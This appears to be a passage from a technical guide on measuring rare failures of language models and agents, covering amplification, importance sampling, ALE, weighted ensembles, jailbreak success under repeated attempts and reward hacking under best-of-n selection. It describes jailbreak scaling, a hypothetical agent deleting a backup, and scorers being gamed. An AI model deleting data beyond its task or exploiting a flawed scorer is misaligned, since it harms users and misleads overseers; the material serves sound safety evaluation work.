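For rare failures, it is better to have a person or a much more careful judge review every flag. In a comparison with 235,000 rollouts per model, that means reading about 540 flagged rollouts in total, a few days' work. Reading the rollouts can greatly change a result, as it did in Kadadekar's review of refusals.

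A monitor's false positives can hide much of the difference between two models. In OpenAI's comparison of its own models on 54,218 recorded coding tasks, a monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 tasks, about 27 of each model's flags would be false. The real counts would then be about 7 and 46, so Sol's count would be more than six times Astra's instead of about twice. OpenAI notes that, outside synthetic tests, every flag at the monitor's highest severity level has been a false positive.

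To estimate how many failures the judge misses, the evaluator can plant known failures, such as commands that delete the backup by unusual methods, and measure what share the judge catches. Reviewing flagged rollouts can't reveal the misses, and a random sample of unflagged rollouts will contain few of them because nearly all of those rollouts are safe. Dividing the confirmed failure rate by the share caught corrects for the misses, provided that the planted failures are about as hard to spot as real ones. If there are no confirmed failures, the evaluator divides the upper bound on the failure rate by the same share. For example, if the judge catches three quarters of failures, finding none in 2,800 rollouts gives an upper bound of about 1 in 700.

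## Estimating failures too rare to count

Distinguishing a deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 by counting takes about 235,000 rollouts per model, and rarer failures take proportionally more. An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities can often use far fewer, for example by sampling from a modified model that fails more often. The modified model can help discover failures that nobody has thought to test for, where a single example is enough. It can also help estimate the rate of a failure that the evaluator can already describe and judge, but the evaluator then needs a way to convert the modified model's failure rate into the original's.

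### Discovering an unknown failure

Suppose the coding agent's developer has no idea that the fine-tune affected backups. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internals of AI models, proposes exaggerating whatever the fine-tune did and reading what comes out. At each step, the software computes the next-token logits of the model before and after the fine-tune, and samples from

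amplified logits = logits after + β × (logits after − logits before)

Both models then read the new token, and the process repeats. β sets the strength of the exaggeration. If the decision to delete the backup depends on one token, each unit of β adds another 0.69 to the log-odds of deletion. At β = 7, the agent deletes the backup in about 1 of 40 decisions instead of 1 of 5,000. A developer who reads 200 outputs should then see about five deletions.

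In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They gave it an unrelated prompt from someone who was fed up with their husband. About 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when β was only 0.3.

Amplification can also give early warning during training. One version of OLMo 2 1B, another small open model, refused one harmful request in all of 50,000 rollouts. After a full run of reinforcement learning, it complied in 1 of 100. When the run was 5% complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 rollouts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25.

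That last result also shows why an amplified rate doesn't estimate the real one. Zero failures in 50,000 rollouts puts the real rate below about 1 in 17,000, hundreds of times lower than the amplified rate of 1 in 25. Goodfire warns that the method finds behaviors but doesn't measure how common they are. A large β also makes the text incoherent, and the method doesn't amplify a failure that both versions share equally, because the difference in logits is zero. The judge needs checking too, since in the medical experiment it labeled the answer "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving" as harmful.

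### Estimating a known failure

Wu and Hilton named the second job low probability estimation and built a test with known answers. They used three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. For each model, they picked tokens that the model ranked first on between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 random inputs, and they measured the true rates by running the model on about 4 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one example by ordinary sampling.

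They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects its estimate for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find an input that does. One version of it splits each of n recorded activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones.

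Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling doesn't work if its search finds no example of the failure, and finding one can be as hard as finding a successful attack.

A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), reports that this often happens for the rarest tokens, making the estimate exactly zero. Recombining activations avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rates, because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu instead break the rare event into stages. An event with probability 1 in a million might become six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance. At each stage, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the target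 token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and measures what share reaches the next threshold. The estimate is the product of these shares.

In their comparison, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and about the same on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because its errors are mostly overestimates. Overestimates may be the better kind of error when deciding whether to release a model.

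Only the input is random in these experiments. The methods below are for the coding agent's problem, a fixed prompt and a random output.

### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes text y, and q(y) the probability that a modified model writes it. The evaluator samples n texts from the modified model, has a judge mark the failures, and gives each failure a weight of p(y)/q(y). The estimate is

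failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the failing samples

A failing text that the modified model writes 1,000 times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is exactly right on average. The modified model writes a failing text y with probability q(y), and each occurrence counts as p(y)/q(y) of a failure, where p(y) is the text's probability under the original model. Its average contribution is p(y), and adding up p(y) over all failing texts gives the original model's failure rate. The only requirement is that the modified model can write every failing text that the original can.

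Suppose a modified version of the two-token agent from the first section writes each of the two failing commands 10% of the time, and the evaluator samples it 1,000 times.

| Text | Original model | Modified model | Weight | Times sampled | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete backup | 0.00009 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 104 | 0.0936 |
| backup delete | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 96 | 0.0096 |

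The weights add up to 0.1032. Dividing by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 1.03 in 10,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 8.5% of the rate. Reaching the same precision by counting the original agent's deletions would take about 1.4 million rollouts.

Real texts are much longer, and their weights vary much more, because differences in log-probability add up over the tokens. Random differences of 0.1 nats on each of 200 tokens typically change a text's weight by a factor of about four in either direction. With larger differences, a handful of samples can make up nearly the whole estimate, so its value depends on whether those samples happen to be drawn.

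### Steering a model toward failure

The ideal modified model would write only failing texts, in the same relative proportions as the original. Every sample would then have a weight equal to the failure rate, so a single sample would reveal the rate. Nobody can build this model without already knowing all the failures, but Angell and colleagues try to approximate it.

They start with activation steering. They record the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. Strong steering produces more failures, but it also moves the model further from the original and makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways:

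- They mix some of the original model's token probabilities into the steered ones. If the original makes up 10% of the mixture, no token can have a weight above 10.
- They can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. All later tokens then have a weight of exactly 1. This suits refusals, which depend heavily on how the answer begins.

A pilot run on a tenth of the requests chooses the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

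Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, and 1,000 samples from the steered model gave similar rates for most of them. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. They found the same advantage for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it was largest where the behavior was rarest.

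These comparisons provide little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. They leave out requests for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful answer, and a direct estimate of 1 in 10,000 rests on one harmful answer. Some of the estimates are much lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and confirming that rate by counting would take an impractical number of samples.

### Extrapolating along a path between two models

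Another approach, logit-path extrapolation, works without weights. It varies the dial α from the section on converting shifts, where α = 0 is the model before the fine-tune and α = 1 is the model after it. The evaluator counts failures at settings where they are common, plots the logarithm of the failure rate against α, and extends a straight line back to the models of interest.

For the backup agent, if deletion depends on a single token, the expected number of deletions in 1,000 rollouts is 13 at α = 7, 25 at α = 8, 49 at α = 9 and 93 at α = 10. A line through these four points gives a rate of about 2.4 in 10,000 at α = 1, slightly above the true rate of 2 in 10,000. The estimate is high because the rate begins to level off at the higher values of α, which makes the line less steep.

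Chance is a bigger problem, because with so few deletions the slope is typically off by about 0.09. Extrapolating back to α = 1 turns this into a factor-of-two error in the estimate. The method took only 4,000 rollouts, but its error is as large as the change the fine-tune caused.

Reichherzer and colleagues tried this with a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned for security. The model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its timing, and a plain equality test counted as a failure. Because the fine-tune had made this failure rarer, they turned the dial in the opposite direction, past the original model. Four settings and 4,096 judged rollouts gave rates within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts that took 87 times as many rollouts. They attributed part of this success to luck, since they had chosen the four settings by eye and the straight line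 no longer held two settings further out.

### Amplify, locate, estimate

Their own method, ALE, replaces the choice by eye with a rule and needs judged rollouts at only one setting.

ALE first amplifies the failure by reversing the fine-tune, as above, and then finds a good amplification setting without using the judge. The researchers sample 128 outputs at each of a dozen or more settings and measure the KL divergence from the original model. If a modified model always failed, and its failures had the same proportions as the original's, this divergence would equal minus the logarithm of the original failure rate, or 9.21 nats for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The divergence rises as the amplification gets stronger, then levels off. ALE uses the level it reaches to calculate a rough failure rate for every setting, then picks the strongest setting at which the logarithm of that rate is still rising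 in a straight line. It uses the rough rates only to choose where to measure, not to calculate the final estimate.

The third step is to sample 1,024 new outputs at that setting and have the judge mark the failures. The fraction of outputs that fail gives the height of the line. Its slope is calculated from the token probabilities of the failing outputs, using the earlier rule for the slope of the failure rate. In the secret-token example, ALE picked a setting where 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed.

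For the backup agent, the evaluator could measure at α = 8 and expect 25 deletions in 1,000 rollouts. If deletion depends on one token, every deletion gives the same slope, 0.68, so only the count varies by chance. The estimate at α = 1 is 0.025 × exp(−7 × 0.68), or about 2.2 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 20%. Real failures are worded differently and so have different slopes, which makes the advantage smaller. With the same number of judged rollouts, ALE's typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four settings.

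Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, with direct counts. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. Most direct tests with 1,024 rollouts per model would have found no failures.

ALE saves more judging than sampling. On the 29 rates for short pieces of code, it used 14,300 judged rollouts, while importance sampling with a judged pilot used 56,100. ALE also scanned rollouts without judging them, which brought its total to 50,200. Importance sampling was slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 1.19 compared with 1.36 for ALE. ALE is therefore most useful when the judge is a person or an expensive model.

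ALE's estimates also depend on the amplification setting the evaluator chooses. When the researchers turned the amplification up by one more unit, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three, because the failure rate had begun to level off. ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the outputs fail at the chosen setting. The researchers added this rule after one case in which 698 of 1,024 outputs failed and ALE would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. All the tests used one model, fixed prompts and short code.

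An error of a factor of three is small enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, but the backup agent's developer wants to detect a doubling. Estimating both versions from the same batch might help, since some errors would cancel in the ratio. In the published results for longer pieces of code, five tasks have direct counts for both versions, and ALE's ratios for those tasks were off by factors of about 1.1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 3.8. The developer could use ALE to rule out a hundredfold increase, but should count failures to confirm a doubling.

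### When the amplified model fails in a different way

These estimates all depend on the modified model failing in the same ways as the original. Suppose a modified version of the two-token agent deletes the backup in 20% of runs, almost always by writing "backup delete". Nine tenths of the original's deletions come from writing "delete backup", which the modified version does only once in 100,000 runs.

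An evaluator who samples this model 1,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing "delete backup". The roughly 200 deletions in the batch then all have a weight of 0.00005, so the estimate is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the other 1% of batches, "delete backup" usually appears once, with a weight of 9, and the estimate is about 90 times too high. The average over many batches is exactly right, but that doesn't help an evaluator who runs only one. The usual batch also looks reliable, because it contains about 200 failures with identical weights. Path extrapolation can make the same mistake, because the line follows "backup delete" down to that command's rate and misses "delete backup".

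Something similar happened in one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, in which the model had to convert a file from one format to another. The fine-tune taught it to read the file with a safe function, so reversing the fine-tune brought back the unsafe one. But in two fine-tuned versions, every program that failed in the direct count used the safe function and failed because it didn't catch an error. The amplified batch contained none of those programs for one version and about an eighth of them for the other.

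Importance sampling gave an estimate 11 times too high for the first version and 24 times too low for the second. ALE's estimate was 0.86 times the direct count for the first and about eight times too low for the second. In a different task, where the amplified batch again contained none of the failing programs, importance sampling was 77 times too low and ALE was 1.3 times too high. Extrapolation may be more accurate in such cases, but an unseen kind of failure may not become rarer at the same rate as the kinds in the batch.

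Very uneven weights are a warning sign of this problem. In one of the tests, a single text supplied 99.1% of an estimate, and a batch sampled with stronger amplification happened not to include it, so the estimated rate was 283 times too low. Evenly spread weights don't rule the problem out, though, as the backup example shows. A more informative check is to compare the failures in the batch with any that the original model has produced in earlier tests or in real use. A second modified model, made differently, may also reveal new kinds of failure.

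The check that takes the least compute is to write down other ways to fail and compute their probabilities under the original model, which takes one pass per text. In the example, "delete backup" alone has a probability of 9 in 100,000, so the total failure rate must be at least that high, and the estimate of 1 in 100,000 is too low.

### Following promising beginnings

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use Weighted Ensemble, a method from physics simulations. They sample every token from the original model rather than a modified one, but devote more of their samples to beginnings that look likely to end in failure.

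The program starts many texts at once and gives them equal weights that add up to one. After a few tokens, it sorts the unfinished texts into groups. It adds copies to small groups and drops texts from large ones until each group has about the same number. It then divides each group's total weight equally among its members. It repeats this several times as the texts grow. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the texts that failed. Copying and dropping don't change the weight of any group, so the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups.

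Suppose 1,000 copies of the two-token agent write their first token. About 900 write "delete", 99 write "logs" and perhaps one writes "backup". The program evens these out to about 333 each, so each "backup" copy has a weight of 0.001/333, or about 3 in a million. About three of the "backup" copies continue with "delete", and their weights add up to about 1 in 100,000, the correct rate for that command. Ordinary sampling with 1,000 rollouts would almost certainly miss it.

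The method doesn't help with "delete backup", because the unlikely token comes last and there are no promising texts to copy before it appears. Only 333 texts now begin with "delete", so 97% of runs would miss this command, compared with 91% for ordinary sampling. Weighted Ensemble works best when a failure develops gradually and the program can detect its early stages.

Liu and colleagues therefore chose the groups carefully, using the model's internal activations early in the text and the judge's score for the unfinished text later on. They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. The best grouping was about as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by the judge's score alone was worse than ordinary sampling, and random grouping was worse still.

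A gain of about two is modest, and single runs remained very noisy. With 14,336 samples per run, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 1.5 times their average. The direct count used as a reference also contains only about 13 toxic stories, too few to support fine comparisons between methods.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. In the three categories they highlight, their average estimates differed from the direct counts by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. However, failures in these categories were common enough to count directly, at rates between 0.25% and 3.8%.

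Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes, because its samples remain useful. The researchers lowered the threshold for a toxic story, which made such stories more than six times as common, and estimated the new rate from the old samples. Most versions of Weighted Ensemble gave rates within about 2% of the direct count. Two methods that had targeted their sampling at the old definition gave rates about 60% too low.

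### Searching the tree of continuations

A language model's possible outputs form a tree, with one branch for each possible next token. The two-token agent's tree is small enough to add up the probabilities of every failing text. A real model's tree is far too large for this, but part of it can still be useful.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates lower bounds on a model's failure rate. Each failing text has a known probability, so the total for all the failing texts found so far can't exceed the true rate. If the judge is right about which texts fail, this bound is certain, rather than holding with 95% confidence. The search first explores likely beginnings whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. When the judge flags an unfinished text, the program adds that text's whole probability to the total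 and stops extending it. This works only if nothing written later can undo the failure, which is true when the judge searches for forbidden words but not when it assesses the answer as a whole.

With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million for one request to Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures, which put the rate below about 5%. The true rate could be anywhere between these bounds, which are five orders of magnitude apart. At temperature 0.2, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 billion billion. Every token has positive probability, so showing that a failure is possible isn't informative by itself. The lower bound is useful when it is high enough to be worrying or shows that another estimate is too low.

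Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, follow only the likely branches. At each of the first eight tokens, they keep the most likely options until these cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. This leaves at most 256 beginnings for a judge to read. Their estimate is the total probability of the harmful ones.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests. None of the models gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding, but the probability of a harmful beginning was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. This probability also helps predict what full answers will contain. The researchers rewrote 30 of the requests with each of 18 known jailbreak templates and sampled 100 answers to every version. Versions with a higher probability of a harmful beginning tended to get more harmful answers,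 with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the model.

This quickly finds refusals that are close to a tie, but it doesn't measure rare failures. Like a top-p cutoff, it would drop both of the two-token agent's failing texts and give an estimate of exactly zero.

### Choosing a method

No published study has tested any of these methods on an agent that takes many steps, and most of them need access that, for closed models, only the developer has. The resource requirements in the table come from different models and tasks, so they are only rough estimates.

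| Method | Access required | Cost in the tests | Lowest rate tested | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-difference amplification (Goodfire), for discovery only | Next-token probabilities of two versions | Two models run for every token | Found a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Makes failures look far more common than they are |
| Activation methods (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | 65,536 model runs in the original test | 1 in a billion, in tiny models | The fitted distribution is wrong far from ordinary inputs |
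| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | 500 to 1,000 samples per prompt, plus a pilot | About 1 in 10,000 | The steered model rarely writes the original's failures |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Next-token probabilities of two versions | 4,096 judged rollouts in one example | A few in 100,000 | Small errors in the slope grow with distance |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities of two versions | 1,024 judged rollouts and about 2,500 unjudged ones | A few in 100,000 | The failure rate doesn't follow a straight line |
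| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue unfinished texts; activations for the best results | 14,336 samples per estimate | About 1 in 80,000 | Nothing early in the text signals the failure |
| Lower bound from a tree (Nazeri and colleagues) | Model weights | About 1,000 tokens | No minimum | The bound is far below the true rate |
| Tree of likely branches (Kapoor and colleagues) | Next-token probabilities | Up to 256 beginnings of eight tokens per prompt | About 1 in 500 | Leaves out unlikely tokens |

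## Repeated attempts, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

All of these methods estimate how often a single output fails, but the failure rate in practice can be much higher. An attacker may retry a request until it works, software may generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, and training may reward a failure so that the model repeats it. In the worst case, 100 attempts or 100 outputs raise a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 1%, and a little over 100 training updates can raise it to nearly 100%.

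### Attackers who retry

Suppose someone who wants to destroy the backup can make the coding agent repeat the same decision as often as they like. As in a test with zero failures, the chance that n independent attempts all leave the backup alone is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one deletion is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one deletion in 100 attempts is 0.995%. As long as n times p is well below 1, the chance is close to n times p, so doubling either number roughly doubles it. After the fine-tune, the chance in 100 attempts is about 2%. The attacker needs about 6,900 attempts before the fine-tune, and 3,500 after it, for an even chance of a deletion. For a rare failure, a rise of 0.69 in log-odds helps an attacker as much as doubling the number of attempts.

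The formula assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw. Under greedy decoding, repeating the same prompt gives the same output, so retrying helps only if the attacker changes the prompt. The attacker also has to recognize a success, which is easy with a deleted backup but can be hard with technical advice. And in a test, the judge's mistakes accumulate along with the model's. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe outputs has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 1,000 attempts against a model that never fails. (An agent can also meet the same decision many times within one run, which the next section covers.)

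### How the risk is spread over prompts

An average failure rate isn't enough to predict how often repeated attempts will produce a failure. Suppose a model fails in 1% of attempts, averaged over a large set of prompts. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one failure, for four ways of distributing those failures across the prompts.

| Failure rates of the prompts | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
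|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Mostly near zero, a few high (a Beta distribution with α = 0.1) | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 10% for a tenth of prompts, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for one prompt in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When risk is concentrated in a few prompts, most failures occur on prompts where the model has already failed. Repeated attempts on the other prompts produce few or no failures.

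The spread also determines how much a small shift matters. If a fine-tune raises the log-odds of failure by 0.69 on every prompt, the share that fails within 100 attempts rises from 63% to 86% in the top row and from 22% to 27% in the second. In the other two rows it hardly changes. An evaluator who wants to know what a persistent attacker can do therefore needs a failure rate for each prompt. (The section "Forecasting failures at deployment scale" covers the highest-risk prompt among many.)

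### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Measuring each prompt's failure rate takes many samples, and the prompts with the lowest rates show no failures. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore assume a shape for the whole distribution of rates. Their method, SABER, uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. The Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a small α means that many prompts have rates close to zero.

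If a prompt has failure rate θ, it survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of prompts that are still unbroken, which for large N is a power law:

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. In the second row of the table α is 0.1, so each tenfold increase in attempts still leaves 79% of the unbroken prompts unbroken, and halving their number takes about 1,000 times as many attempts. With α at 1, twice as many attempts would be enough. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes the risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

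To use the method, the evaluator makes n attempts on each prompt, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The prediction starts from the share of prompts broken within n attempts and extends it along the power law:

share broken within N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken within n) × (n/N)^α

If 100 attempts break 60% of the prompts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%.

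Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ as p, was off by 12.04 points.

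The simpler method assigns zero risk to a request with no successes in 100 attempts. But a request with a true success rate of 1 in 500 has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. The simpler method never overestimated the risk in the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. SABER underestimated it in nine of them, but by much less than the simpler method did. In SABER's worst case, the true share was 88.6%, while SABER predicted 82.5% and the simpler method predicted 67.0%.

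The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three cases, SABER used data from 200 attempts per request to predict that the attacker would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to break 95% of the requests. The attacker actually needed 484, 320 and 223.

More attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous, so an evaluator who tries each attack only once per request may focus on the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another with a single attempt but more successful with 15. With 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 93% of the requests and the other method on 75%.

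The test extends the number of attempts only tenfold, in a setting where 1,000 attempts broke at least 72% of the requests. For a model whose success rates are mostly below 1 in 10,000, the prediction would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the rate distribution near zero, which can't be checked with 100 attempts per request. The fitted α is also specific to one set of requests, one attack and one judge, and a developer who fine-tunes the model has to fit it again.

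### Polynomial and exponential growth

Under a power law, some prompts survive for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, explain when this happens. Let P be the probability that a prompt gets a safe output, which varies between prompts. The unbroken share after k attempts is the average of Pᵏ. As k grows, only the safest prompts contribute much to this average, and it approaches

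C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here e^(−μ) is the upper limit of P over all prompts, and ν is larger when prompts near that limit are rarer. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. SABER's Beta distribution is one such case, with ν equal to α. If even the safest prompts fail 1% of the time, μ is about 0.01 and the unbroken share shrinks exponentially. After 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1 prompt in 20,000 would be unbroken.

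In Halder and colleagues' experiments, growth was polynomial when the attacker only repeated the request. Under a strong attack, it became much closer to exponential for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, but stayed roughly polynomial for a stronger model that the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5. One explanation is that, under attack, the small model had a substantial chance of failing on every prompt, while the stronger model remained almost perfectly safe on some prompts.

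The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart in a short test, because the exponential factor has little effect until k is around 1/μ. If the safest prompts fail once in a million attempts, the curve looks polynomial for hundreds of thousands of attempts. With a finite set of prompts and sampling without truncation, the curve must eventually become exponential, because every text has some probability and so even the safest prompt has some chance of failing, but this may take far more attempts than anyone can make.

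### Keeping the highest-scoring draft

Best-of-n selection also draws many outputs, but the user gets only one. (Feng and colleagues use "Best-of-N" for repeated attempts, where one success is enough.) Suppose the coding agent drafts 100 commands for each decision and the software runs the highest-scoring one. The scorer might be a simple rule or a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an output.

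If the score is the amount of disk space a command frees, and the backup is the largest file on the disk, a command that deletes the backup is selected whenever the agent drafts one. The failure rate is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 1%, the same as with repeated attempts. If the score is unrelated to whether a command deletes the backup, the failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000. If commands that delete the backup always score lowest, one is selected only when all 100 drafts delete the backup, which has probability pⁿ, effectively zero.

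Most scorers will fall somewhere in between. Suppose commands that delete the backup score higher than a fraction u of all drafts. One of these commands is selected only if the other n − 1 drafts all score lower, which has a probability of about uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n drafts could be the one selected, so selection multiplies the rate of a rare failure by about n × uⁿ⁻¹.

| Where the failing commands score | Change in failure rate, best of 10 | Change in failure rate, best of 100 |
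|---|---|---|
| Above all others | × 10 | × 100 |
| 99th percentile | × 9.1 | × 37 |
| 95th percentile | × 6.3 | × 0.62 |
| 90th percentile | × 3.9 | × 0.003 |
| Median | × 0.02 | effectively zero |

With 100 drafts, the failure becomes more common than in a single draft only if it scores in about the top 4.5%. With 10 drafts, the top 23% is enough. A failure at the 99th percentile is 37 times as common with 100 drafts as with one. With 1,000 drafts, it is over 20 times rarer than with one, because some other command almost always scores higher. A safety test at one value of n is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate at another value, whether higher or lower.

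### Divergence under selection

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model has a simple upper limit:

KL divergence ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The right-hand side is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the winning drafts, and the limit is exact when no two drafts can have the same score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit the limit to Beirami and colleagues. For n = 100 it is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats per output, and for n = 1,000 only 5.9.

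A rare failure can become much more common with very little divergence, so this slow growth is not reassuring. Raising the failure rate from 0.01% to 1% takes only 0.036 nats, a hundredth of the limit for n = 100. The limit isn't a useful cap on the damage either, because a model that could move the full 3.6 nats in any direction could fail 47% of the time.

For rare failures, a better bound is that best-of-n selection can't make any output more than n times as likely. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n returns only outputs that the original model sampled, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces that exploit and how many drafts are drawn. A developer who knows that the model's failure rate is at most 1 in a million per draft can draw 100 drafts and be sure that the failure rate after selection is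 below 1 in 10,000, however bad the scorer is.

### When the scorer is wrong

A scorer that is right on average can still overrate the draft it ranks highest. A draft can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and the top-scoring draft is more likely to be overrated as the number of drafts, n, grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. As n grows, the score keeps rising, while true quality may rise at first and then fall. The paper calls the n at which true quality peaks the hacking threshold.

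They demonstrated this with 60,000 answers to one prompt from a small open model, using a scorer that ranked most answers correctly but reversed the order of the top few percent. True quality rose and then fell as n increased. Even when the scorer was wrong about only the top 5%, choosing less aggressively gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and treated the larger one as the truth. Quality rose and then fell for some of the small models, while others were wrong so consistently that it was best not to select at all.

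Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study which kinds of error cause the fall. They note that with 64 drafts, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, a region that has almost no influence on the usual accuracy measures. They assume that the score is the true quality plus a random error, and that quality has a maximum. What happens at large n then depends on how common very large errors are:

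- If the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is good evidence of high quality. More drafts always help.
- If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat more large values, quality levels off below the maximum.
- If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are not much rarer than large ones, an extreme score says almost nothing about quality. Quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen draft.

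These results assume that the scorer's errors are equally large for good and bad outputs. When they are largest for the worst outputs, best-of-n selection can do worse than choosing at random, even if the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where this happened, the scorer still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

Gui and colleagues then checked 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The other six combinations were all in code generation. In one of them, accuracy peaked when the reward model chose between two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. In three others, accuracy fell as soon as there was a second answer to choose from, and the total loss ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. The backup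 agent's developer should take this seriously because the agent writes commands, although the study measured whether programs were correct, not whether they did damage.

Both groups propose limiting n. Khalaf and colleagues use outputs with known true quality to calculate the n at which quality stops rising. Gui and colleagues set a cap only where the top-scoring answers are worse than average. They choose the cap on half of their data and test it on the other half. For the six problem cases, their cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 drafts. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good at predicting where a cap would help, so a developer who has only that measure can still use it as a warning.

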